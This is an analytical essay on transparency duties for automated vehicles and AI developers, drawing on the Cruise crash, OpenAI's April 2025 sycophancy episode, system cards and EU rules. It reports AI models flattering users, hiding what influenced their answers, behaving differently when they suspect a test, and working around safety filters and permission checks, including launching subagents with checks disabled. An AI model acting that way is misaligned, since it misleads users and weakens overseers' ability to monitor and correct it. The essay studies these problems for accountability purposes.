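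The idea comes from aviation, where separate investigators look for causes while courts and regulators deal with fault. The law commissions whose review led to the Act wanted to bring this no-blame culture to automated driving. They reasoned that people are more candid when the questioner is not trying to punish them, and that investigators looking for someone to blame tend to stop at the last person who made a mistake, when the cause of an automated vehicle's crash may be a design decision made years earlier.

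A victim's family could reasonably object that somebody should answer for a death. The Act leaves it to the police, the courts and the regulator to hold someone responsible. It also makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information about their vehicles or give false information, and the offense is more serious if someone dies or is badly injured. The Act therefore treats an honest engineering mistake very differently from a dishonest account of it, which seems right. This arrangement is still untested. In 2025 the government said it would implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

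### Cruise, October 2023

Cruise was a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. Engineers from the consulting firm Exponent later found that the car's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, which led the car to pull over instead of staying where it was.

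A crash recorder like the one in Regulation 160 could have missed the dragging. Hitting a pedestrian may not slow a car enough to trigger the recorder, which samples the impact for only a quarter of a second, and the dragging began after that. A log like the one in Regulation 157, which doesn't apply to robotaxis, would have listed a collision and then another maneuver, but wouldn't have shown that a person was under the car. Cruise's cameras captured the dragging, and the company had the video by the next morning.

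Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what the company said after the crash, and published the firm's report in January 2024. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on October 3. Staff planned to play the full video in those meetings without explaining it. Quinn Emanuel concluded that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave a different account in its suspension order, saying that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped.

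| Audience | What Cruise provided | What was missing | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | A statement that the car had braked aggressively, and a clip of the collision | The dragging | Public loss of trust |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | A meeting and a video, whose length is disputed | Any mention of the dragging | Permits suspended on October 24, 2023 |
| NHTSA | A meeting, a video and written crash reports | The dragging, from the first two written reports | $1.5 million penalty |
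| California Public Utilities Commission | An initial account of the collision | The dragging, for 15 days | $112,500 penalty |

The Department of Motor Vehicles learned about the dragging from another government agency. It then asked Cruise for the longer video, which it received on October 13. The department suspended the permits, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation of safety information.

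Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and said executives had been preoccupied with correcting press reports that wrongly blamed Cruise for the first collision. Ten months later, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. The admission deserves more weight than the law firm's finding on intent, since Cruise was paying the firm and had strong reasons to resist the prosecutors. The three financial penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company backed by General Motors. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country within days, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business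 in December 2024.

Cruise could legitimately have given these audiences different amounts of detail, since NHTSA needed braking data and the press did not. But people who heard only the short version believed that the car had hit a pedestrian and stopped, when in fact it had moved again and dragged her. A company can check for this problem by asking whether someone who had read its fullest account would accept the shortest one as a fair summary. The check has to cover what the company says or writes, because a regulator who is given a video may miss the worst part of it. An AI developer could make the same mistake by sending investigators thousands of pages of logs without describing the most serious events in them.

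NHTSA's current order would not fully prevent a repeat. A company would have to describe the dragging in the narrative it sends the agency, but it could ask to redact that passage from the public copy. The public might then read only that the car had hit someone. A better rule would let companies redact the explanation of why their software made a mistake, but not the description of what the vehicle did to a person.

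## What chatbot users are told, and the ChatGPT update of April 2025

Crash reports mostly serve people who read them for work, whereas a chatbot user sees little more than the chat window. The company can change the model behind that window overnight. OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025, when 500 million people were using it each week, and had to reverse the change within days.

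The update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

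### What users were told

OpenAI had never given users much detail about such changes. It lists them on its *Model Release Notes* web page, where it introduced an August 2024 update with a joke about "bug fixes and performance improvements". It added that it would have liked to explain exactly how the responses differed, but that measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem. In November 2024 it announced an update to a smaller model without describing the change.

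The timeline below uses dates from OpenAI and from The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), which reported on the episode as it happened.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did | What it told users |
|---|---|---|
| April 24–25 | Released the update | Release note: better memory and science skills, and "subtle changes to the way it responds" |
| April 26–28 | Changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede each conversation | Posts on X by its chief executive, Sam Altman: the model "glazes too much" and is "too sycophant-y and annoying" |
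| April 28–29 | Restored the previous version, for free users first | Release note: update withdrawn because of overly agreeable responses |
| By April 30 | | Short blog post: too much weight on short-term feedback |
| May 2 | | Detailed account of the training, the tests and the decision to release |

While the update was live, OpenAI's release note was the main official description of it. The note presented the new style as an improvement that would guide conversations toward "productive outcomes", so it gave someone who got bad advice that weekend no reason to doubt the advice. Altman's posts were a better warning, but only for people who happened to see them.

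OpenAI's first blog post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, did not mention that anyone had doubted the update before its release. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, called that post "relatively thin" and compared OpenAI's May 2 account to a good postmortem of a service outage.

In the longer account, OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes, each of which looked good on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, part of the score that determines which responses training makes more likely. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

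OpenAI also admitted that some of its expert testers had found the model's behavior slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests used to approve a release tracked it. The test results looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company released it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI could hardly have warned users on April 25 about flattery it hadn't measured. But it could have told them that it was now training on their ratings, that it hadn't tested for sycophancy and that some testers had doubts. Few users would have read this, but a journalist or researcher could have started testing for flattery on the first day. The April 25 note fails the check suggested by the Cruise crash, because nobody who had read the May 2 account would call the note a fair summary.

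### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI acknowledged that it had expected the update's effect to be subtle and so had not proactively announced it. It also acknowledged that its release notes had too little information. It promised to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models and explain the known limitations of incremental updates. It also said that problems with a model's personality could now block a release.

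The release notes up to August 2026 suggest that OpenAI has only partly kept its promises about communication. Some entries are now quite specific. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI told users that an update would reduce teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". But it released an update to another model, o4-mini, without mentioning it in the notes. The update first appeared there less than a week later, in June 2025, when OpenAI was already withdrawing it after its monitoring tools had detected more flagged content.

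A longer delay began on January 10, 2026, when OpenAI reduced how long one of its models thought before answering at two settings and accidentally did the same to a third, Extended, which was meant for people who wanted more thinking. OpenAI first listed the change in the notes on February 4, when it corrected the mistake, so for 25 days a user who suspected that the answers had become worse could not have confirmed it there.

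OpenAI still rarely lists known limitations in its release notes. In June 2025 it warned that a voice update might occasionally reduce audio quality and produce sounds resembling ads. Between January and May 2026 it published five notes about changes to the style or personality of its Instant models, the type of change that went wrong in April 2025. None of the five listed a limitation in the model's behavior.

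### What users receive now

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of chatbots and other interactive AI systems to ensure that users know they are talking to a machine. The EU postponed other parts of the Act in July but, as the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains, did not change the substance of Article 50's duties. The article also requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. That duty began on August 2 for new systems and on December 2 for those already on the market.

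The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are strict about the form of the notice. It is not enough for a company to rely on its terms and conditions, call the chatbot an "assistant" or state that the system uses a large language model. One prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as AI companions, health advice and conversations with children. An AI agent that books a table or negotiates a contract should also disclose whom it is acting for.

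Companies do not have to tell users that they are dealing with an AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Otherwise, failing to tell them can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

An inspector can easily check for such a notice. But the Commission also wants the notice to prevent over-reliance and help people decide how far to trust a system, which seems too much to expect. People who chose to open ChatGPT in April 2025 presumably knew it was an AI, and knowing this did little to protect them from its flattery.

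Developers also publish usage policies, which set out what customers may not do with a model. These are mostly rules for users, so they give little help in predicting how the model will behave. The documents in which developers describe how they want their models to behave are more useful for this. OpenAI's Model Spec includes an order of authority for conflicting instructions, with some rules that neither developers nor users can override. Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets out the values the company wants the model to have and how to weigh them.

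OpenAI announces changes to the Model Spec in its release notes. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17, and in August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Such a document makes a company's intentions public, but users also need to know how often the model departs from them. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April 2025 update, which flattered users anyway. The document was still useful afterward, because it made the flattery harder for OpenAI to defend as a design choice.

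OpenAI describes its safety tests in system cards for big launches, but that leaves users with much less evidence about a routine update.

### Asking a model why it did something

A user who doubts an answer can ask the model to explain it, which corresponds to level 3 for users in IEEE 7001. It is hard to check whether the explanation is accurate.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) offers a workable test of whether a model's explanation is faithful. Suppose a model judges that Jordan, a character in a story, is a generous colleague. Someone then adds the word "secretly" to the story, and the model decides that Jordan was taking credit for something. A faithful explanation of the second answer would mention the added word, since it changed the result. An explanation that left it out could sound sensible and still be wrong about the cause.

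In 2025 Anthropic used a similar method to test whether models' written reasoning matched what drove their answers. Its researchers planted hints in multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39%. Anthropic also found that when training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

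Young ran a larger version with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. This happened 10,276 times with the five written hints. The sixth hint, which only reordered the options, rarely worked.

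Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. It found an acknowledgment in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young also used a second method that searched for telltale words and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
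|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor, probably because the second method counted any matching mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. By that stricter standard, the models disclosed the influence of social pressure least often, and social pressure also makes models flatter people. A ChatGPT user who asked in April 2025 why the model had praised their business plan would have had little reason to trust its answer.

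DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, nearly double its score in Anthropic's. The higher score isn't good evidence of progress, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judging differed, and the model may have changed.

Users who read only the final answer may also learn less than the researchers, who could read the models' reasoning. In a rougher keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the models' reasoning mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress what they recognize internally. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told them to select one answer and didn't ask for a justification, so many final answers would have left out the hint anyway.

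These experiments examined reasoning written before the answer, but users usually ask for an explanation afterward. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to explain their judgments about an author's age after revealing the truth. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, but in separate sessions it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence. A model's admitting a bias is therefore poor evidence that it understands the bias or can avoid it.

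People also misidentify the causes of their choices. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites psychology experiments from 1977 in which participants confidently gave reasons that had demonstrably not caused their decisions. Demanding truthful explanations from models may therefore hold them to a higher standard than people. That seems reasonable, because a company can rerun a model with one word of the prompt changed, and nobody can do that with a loan officer.

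Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of check for ordinary conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min", although the code did not treat them as a maximum and a minimum. After the researchers' system renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts. Such a test gives much better evidence than asking the model, and a full investigation costs only about one or two dollars.

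Some of the causes were in text that users of a commercial chatbot normally can't see. When a model helped an employee covertly bypass a safety review, the investigation traced this to a system prompt telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Without seeing the prompt, a user could not have tested this explanation even if the model had offered it.

The researchers also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped another AI predict which edits would change the model's behavior. Training models to predict the effects of such edits worked better, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of prompts. Training them to explain their behavior in their own words, which is what a user would want, gave mixed results. How to judge such explanations is also disputed. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that they are faithful, partly because asking a model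 to explain its decision may change the decision. It also argues that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for these explanations.

### Asking a model what it would do

At level 4 for users, IEEE 7001 includes a function for asking a system "what would you do if … ?" In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well models predict their own behavior on nine evaluations, such as whether a model would lie under pressure or give in when a user pushed back. They measured the correlation between each model's predictions and what it did, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

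The models scored 0.04 when asked directly and 0.24 when shown the exact test items. They scored about the same, 0.28, when asked about capable AI agents in general, so they showed no sign of special knowledge about themselves. They also predicted less harmful behavior when asked about "you" than when asked about a generic agent.

Some earlier results were more encouraging. In work reviewed by *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained to predict their own behavior did so better than other models trained to predict it. The paper accepts that models have this advantage but does not regard it as proof that they can observe their own processing. Blandfort and Pawar also taught models to make narrow predictions about themselves, but the training changed the behavior they were predicting. For now, a user would learn more from published test results than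 from asking the model.

### What a user tier can promise

Transparency obligations to users can cover information that a company can supply without relying on what the model says about itself. The company can tell users clearly that they are dealing with an AI, and give them a dated note whenever it changes a model's behavior, including through a system prompt or a thinking-time setting. The note should appear no later than the change and list which behaviors the company tested, what it found and which relevant behaviors it did not test. A checker could mark each of these items as present or absent.

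When a company withdraws an update, it should tell users when the update was live and what kinds of answers they may want to reconsider. In its release note of April 29, OpenAI told users that the flattering model was gone, but did not say that they might want a second opinion on advice the model had already given them.

For AI agents, the tier can include a record of what the agent did, such as the files it opened and the messages it sent, as long as the software produces it, rather than the model writing it from memory. This would give users some of the protection that IEEE 7001 gives investigators, who can check explanations against a log.

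The tier cannot yet include a guarantee that a chatbot will answer "why did you do that?" truthfully or "what would you do?" reliably. A company can still offer both functions, with a label warning that the model's answers about itself may be wrong, but they should not count as transparency. A developer could make them count by publishing how often its model's explanations correctly predict the effect of editing a prompt, measured on ordinary conversations, and having an outsider repeat a sample of the tests.

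## Model cards and system cards as documents for everyone

Developers list changes to a chatbot in release notes, but for almost everything else about a model they send every audience to one document, the model card. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a record of one or two pages that a developer would publish with a trained model, under nine headings including intended use, training data and ethical considerations. The main aim was to show how well a model worked for different groups of people, since a smile detector might do well on average but badly on older faces.

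A two-page model card was enough for a model that did one thing. The cards grew longer as developers added safety tests for general-purpose models, which can do thousands of things, some of them dangerous. OpenAI called its 2023 document for GPT-4 a system card, a name that also covers the safeguards around a model.

### A 2026 card, sorted by audience

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is at least 210 pages long. Both names refer to the same model. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking. Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards in Mythos, which is for vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the version released in November.

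| Part of the September card | Pages | Who could use it most |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, policies and outside testing | 3 | All audiences |
| Tests for catastrophic risks | 31 | Regulators and auditors |
| Hacking ability and safeguards | 14 | Regulators and security staff |
| Harmful requests, mental health, political bias | 18 | Users |
| Safety of AI agents | 13 | Downstream providers |
| Alignment, including misbehavior in internal use | 49 | Auditors and accident investigators |
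| Model welfare | 27 | Researchers |
| Capabilities | 40 | Downstream providers, and users choosing a model |

The four-page summary includes findings that should change how people use the model. When Mythos 5.1 is unsure of a fact, it is more likely than Mythos 5 to answer anyway, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. It is also more willing than recent Claude models to assert something it knows is false when a system prompt calls for it and it judges the harm to be low. But these warnings appear among results on bioweapons and sabotage, and few users will open a 210-page PDF to find them. Users still need a one-page list of the findings they can act on.

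Downstream providers, the companies that build products on the model, get capability scores and the results of tests for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in text that it reads. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions in its chat site's system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests. Another company's product will have a different prompt, so that company can't assume the same improvement without running its own tests.

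For a regulator, the most important part is Anthropic's decision about each risk threshold. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but not as able to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic sets these thresholds itself. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies for setting such thresholds against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, with only 34%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A regulator who reads that a model is below a threshold learns little if the threshold is vague. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic's decision on new biological weapons but wanted to know what kind of higher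 score would have reversed it.

Auditors would lack the evidence behind some of Anthropic's main judgments. One of its thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up research, and in September the company reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in its pace of AI progress. According to Mowshowitz, METR later put the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three. He thinks the November card should have counted the threshold as crossed. Nobody can settle this from a card, because the answer depends on internal records.

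The alignment results have a similar gap. For the November card, Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during its behavioral tests. In 43% of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behavior. This is a strong objection, because if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, good results overstate its safety, and an auditor needs to know by how much.

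Accident investigators get summaries of incidents. During internal use, Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rarely it launched subagents (AI helpers it delegates work to) with permission checks disabled. In its summary, Anthropic puts these cases at fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored but gives no total. For scale, 0.01% of 100 million outputs would be 10,000 cases. An investigator would need the number of cases and the log of each one.

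None of these audiences learns much about the training data, although the 2019 proposal gave it its own heading. Anthropic describes the data as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. *Behold Mythos!*, DeepLearning.AI's article on the June versions of the models, lists the architecture, number of parameters, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

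Anthropic lists corrections by date at the front of these cards, a practice that deserves copying because it lets readers tell which version someone else has cited. The day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from a different model. It corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within two days of publishing it in June, partly because some figures named the wrong model.

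### STREAM, a standard for describing dangerous-capability tests

A score on a bioweapons test means little without details of the test. McCaslin and colleagues' *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. They fall into six categories:

- what threat the test concerns, and which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out;
- how the developer built and graded the test;
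- which version of the model took it, with which safeguards and with how much help to do its best;
- the scores and their uncertainty;
- how human experts or another point of comparison scored;
- what the developer concluded, and what would prove the conclusion wrong.

A developer can withhold a sensitive detail and still meet the criterion if a third party attests to it.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three cards date from spring 2025, before the standard existed, and were among the most detailed at the time. For most tests, two of the researchers graded each criterion independently, and all three then resolved disagreements. They also invited the companies to challenge the grades.

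The o3 card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. The Opus 4 card met 11 of 23 for its best-described test, and the Gemini card met 5 of 19 for its own. Seven of the criteria were not met by any card for any test. All three cards lacked an example question, full details of how the testers tried to get the model's best performance, and a concrete statement of what would overturn the conclusions.

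Such omissions can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used an easier format with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio, the test's developer, later required models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended format when the o3 card came out, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it, but a note about the easier format would have warned readers. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human scores and found that the model beat experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

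By these standards, Anthropic's September 2026 card is better than its 2025 one. It gives confidence intervals for the same virology test, while the Opus 4 card gave none. It also gives the threshold for a notable score, which is the experts' average of 0.221, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. The card also reports that Anthropic's chemistry experts disagreed, with two comparing the model's help to that of a knowledgeable specialist and a third scoring it zero.

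Much of this detail is for evaluators, so a card could satisfy every STREAM criterion and be even harder for users to read. Outside experts can't judge the tests without the detail, which is a reason to write a separate page for users rather than cut it.

### Late and missing cards

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, at first only to developers building on its models. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get a system card because it was "not a frontier model". This explanation might satisfy a regulator concerned with catastrophic risks, because a less capable model is less likely to add to them. But it doesn't help the downstream providers who were the model's first customers, because they needed to know how easily someone could manipulate it, whether or not OpenAI had a more capable model.

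Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental. The fuller card that Reed and colleagues audited came out on June 27. The "experimental" label was a fair warning that the model might have faults, but people were already using it and would have benefited from a list of the known faults. A rule on model cards should therefore count the publication deadline from the first day anyone outside the company can use the model, whatever the company calls the release.

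### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Cards are only part of what companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of public disclosure, covering what goes into a model (34), the model itself (30) and its use and effects after release (36). Seven companies prepared their own reports for the index. For the other six, including Anthropic, the researchers gathered the information, with some help from AI agents whose findings they checked by hand. The companies could then respond before the scores were final.

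| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers.

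The average in 2024 was 58, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes transparency as having declined in 2025. The 2024 and 2025 averages are not directly comparable. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers updated the indicators and made several stricter. All the companies in the 2024 edition had also submitted reports, and companies that do so tend to score higher. But some of the decline is real. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 and stopped doing so in 2025.

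IBM's score shows that a company can publish most of this information and stay in business, although IBM sells mainly to other businesses and faces different competitive pressures from OpenAI or Anthropic. The index is less helpful for deciding which audience should get which information. The total score includes one point for disclosing how much water training consumed and one for naming the outsiders who tested the model before release, so a company could gain ten points without telling users anything they need. IEEE 7001 avoids this by keeping a separate score for each audience. The index also measures only public disclosure, so a company gets no credit for information it gives a regulator in confidence.

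### Models at work inside the company

A system card normally appears when a model is released, but the company may already have been using the model internally for weeks. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development, after 24 hours of alignment tests. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes fifteen disclosures about such use. They cover any model that does "privileged tasks", such as writing training code, generating training data or testing other models, whether or not the public can also use it. This scope seems right, since an error in a training run does the same damage in both cases.

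They argue mostly by category and leave the placement of several items open. The table sets out the placements they do suggest.

| Category | Publish | Delay or summarize for the public | Reserve for regulators and trusted third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on a few tests of AI research and coding | How the model is related to public ones, after a short delay; the share of internal computing it uses, in summary | Computing figures that the company can't summarize or that might provoke a race |
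| Usage | | Kinds of task, in general terms | The specific processes that use the model, and how long it works without human direction |
| Safety mitigations | General methods of alignment training | An outline of monitoring and other safeguards | Details of safeguards that could expose weaknesses |
| Governance | Policies such as how staff can raise concerns | An outline of access rules and audits | Which employees have access, and the details of audits |

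Outsiders could use information about an internal model's capabilities to judge how fast AI is automating a company's research. If the internal model is a variant of a public one, they can also infer something about its safety training. A rival could use the same facts to learn about a new model early, so Charnock and colleagues would tell auditors and regulators first. They also worry that a visible shift of computing power toward internal research could push competitors to do the same. Delaying publication wouldn't help much with that, but publishing only a summary might.

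The tasks a model performs determine how much harm it could do. For example, a model that generates training data could pass its faults to its successors. Companies may fear criticism if they disclose that they let models work for days without supervision. Charnock and colleagues concede that giving this information only to regulators won't protect a company from a regulator who finds it alarming. It shouldn't, because regulators need the information so that they can object.

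The proposal separates alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch it when it misbehaves. A company can describe how it trains a model to be honest without helping attackers, but a detailed description of a monitoring system could show an intruder, or the model itself, how to avoid detection. Someone outside the company should still see those details, because outside testing can find flaws the company missed. A METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring found several new vulnerabilities.

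**Governance** covers prohibited uses, access, the behavior a company watches for and how it plans to respond. Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their own practices closely. They suggest outside reviewers could agree to keep their findings confidential, which would protect candor but leave the public to trust the reviewers.

Charnock and colleagues would prefer a separate report on internal deployment, because a card tied to a release can miss work that did not contribute to the released model. The company would update the report after any significant change and at least every 90 days. Anthropic already publishes risk reports that cover all its models, and a card for each release. The August 2026 report covered the period up to July 15, so a model first used inside the company on July 16 would not be covered until the next report,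 unless Anthropic released it with a card before then.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies unwilling to disclose all fifteen items start with four: the behaviors they monitor and their planned responses, how their internal models' capabilities differ from those of their public models, the safeguards in place, and the share of changes to the training pipeline (the code and data that produce the next model) that a human expert reviews.

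### Should the human-review figure be public?

Charnock and colleagues seem undecided about where the last of these belongs. They describe the burden of providing it as minimal, but then suggest that it may fit better in private summaries to regulators, because such data could reveal gaps in oversight and raise safety concerns. Their doubt may apply only to an expanded version that also counts the defects reviewers find.

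The legitimate reasons for secrecy do little to justify withholding the basic figure. A percentage contains no personal data or instructions for misuse. A competitor might infer from it how far the company has automated its research, but rounding to the nearest ten points would limit this. Someone trying to slip a harmful change past the reviewers would want to know which changes nobody checks, and the overall share wouldn't reveal that. The other likely reason for withholding it is embarrassment, but Anthropic has already reported something more embarrassing, that its model disabled permission checks.

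A better objection is that the figure could mislead. One company might count only line-by-line reading as review, while another also counts a click on "approve". A company could also raise its share quickly by having staff approve hundreds of changes a day. And a low share might be acceptable if automated review caught more errors than people did. So the company should publish its review method with the figure, and someone independent should check a sample of the reviews.

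The public report should therefore include the rounded share and the review method, but the list of pipeline stages that no human checks should go only to regulators and auditors. A company that has not measured the share should have to disclose that, because otherwise it would have a reason never to measure it.

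## The European Union's documentation form and reports to the AI Office

Under the EU AI Act, a developer records a fixed list of facts about each general-purpose model and gives different recipients different parts of it, whereas everyone gets the same document when a company publishes a system card. Developers of the most capable models also report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models.

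The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. According to the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance, so the AI Office can still find that a signatory has breached the Act.

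### One form, three recipients

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has three boxes beside each item. A cross shows whether the information is for the AI Office, for the national authorities that supervise AI products in each member state, or for downstream providers. These six items show how the recipients differ:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
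|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the developer intends or forbids | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion | The same range |
| Computation used in training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude only | No |
| Methods for dealing with bias in the training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Largest input the model accepts | Yes | No | Yes |
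| Hardware needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

The Commission does not explain each cross, but most of the reasons are easy to infer. Someone building a product needs to know how long a document the model can read and what hardware it runs on, while a national authority rarely does. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. A customer needs only a range for how many there are, and an exact count could help a rival work out how efficiently the developer builds its models.

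The AI Office needs precise figures for training computation because it must apply a legal threshold. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", its term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). A model trained with 9.6 × 10^24 operations is below the threshold and one trained with 1.2 × 10^25 is above it, but both figures round to 10^25.

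Giving two recipients the same fact at different levels of precision is useful, but IEEE 7001 does not include this idea. Rounding the human-review figure would work the same way.

Only the authorities can get the information on bias from the form, which is harder to defend, because a company that builds a tool for screening job applicants has an obvious use for it. The form also has no item for test results or known faults. A downstream provider that wants to understand a model's capabilities and limitations has to ask the developer, which has up to 14 days to answer, barring exceptional circumstances. That is slow if the provider has already noticed a fault, and a provider that hasn't noticed one may not know what to ask about.

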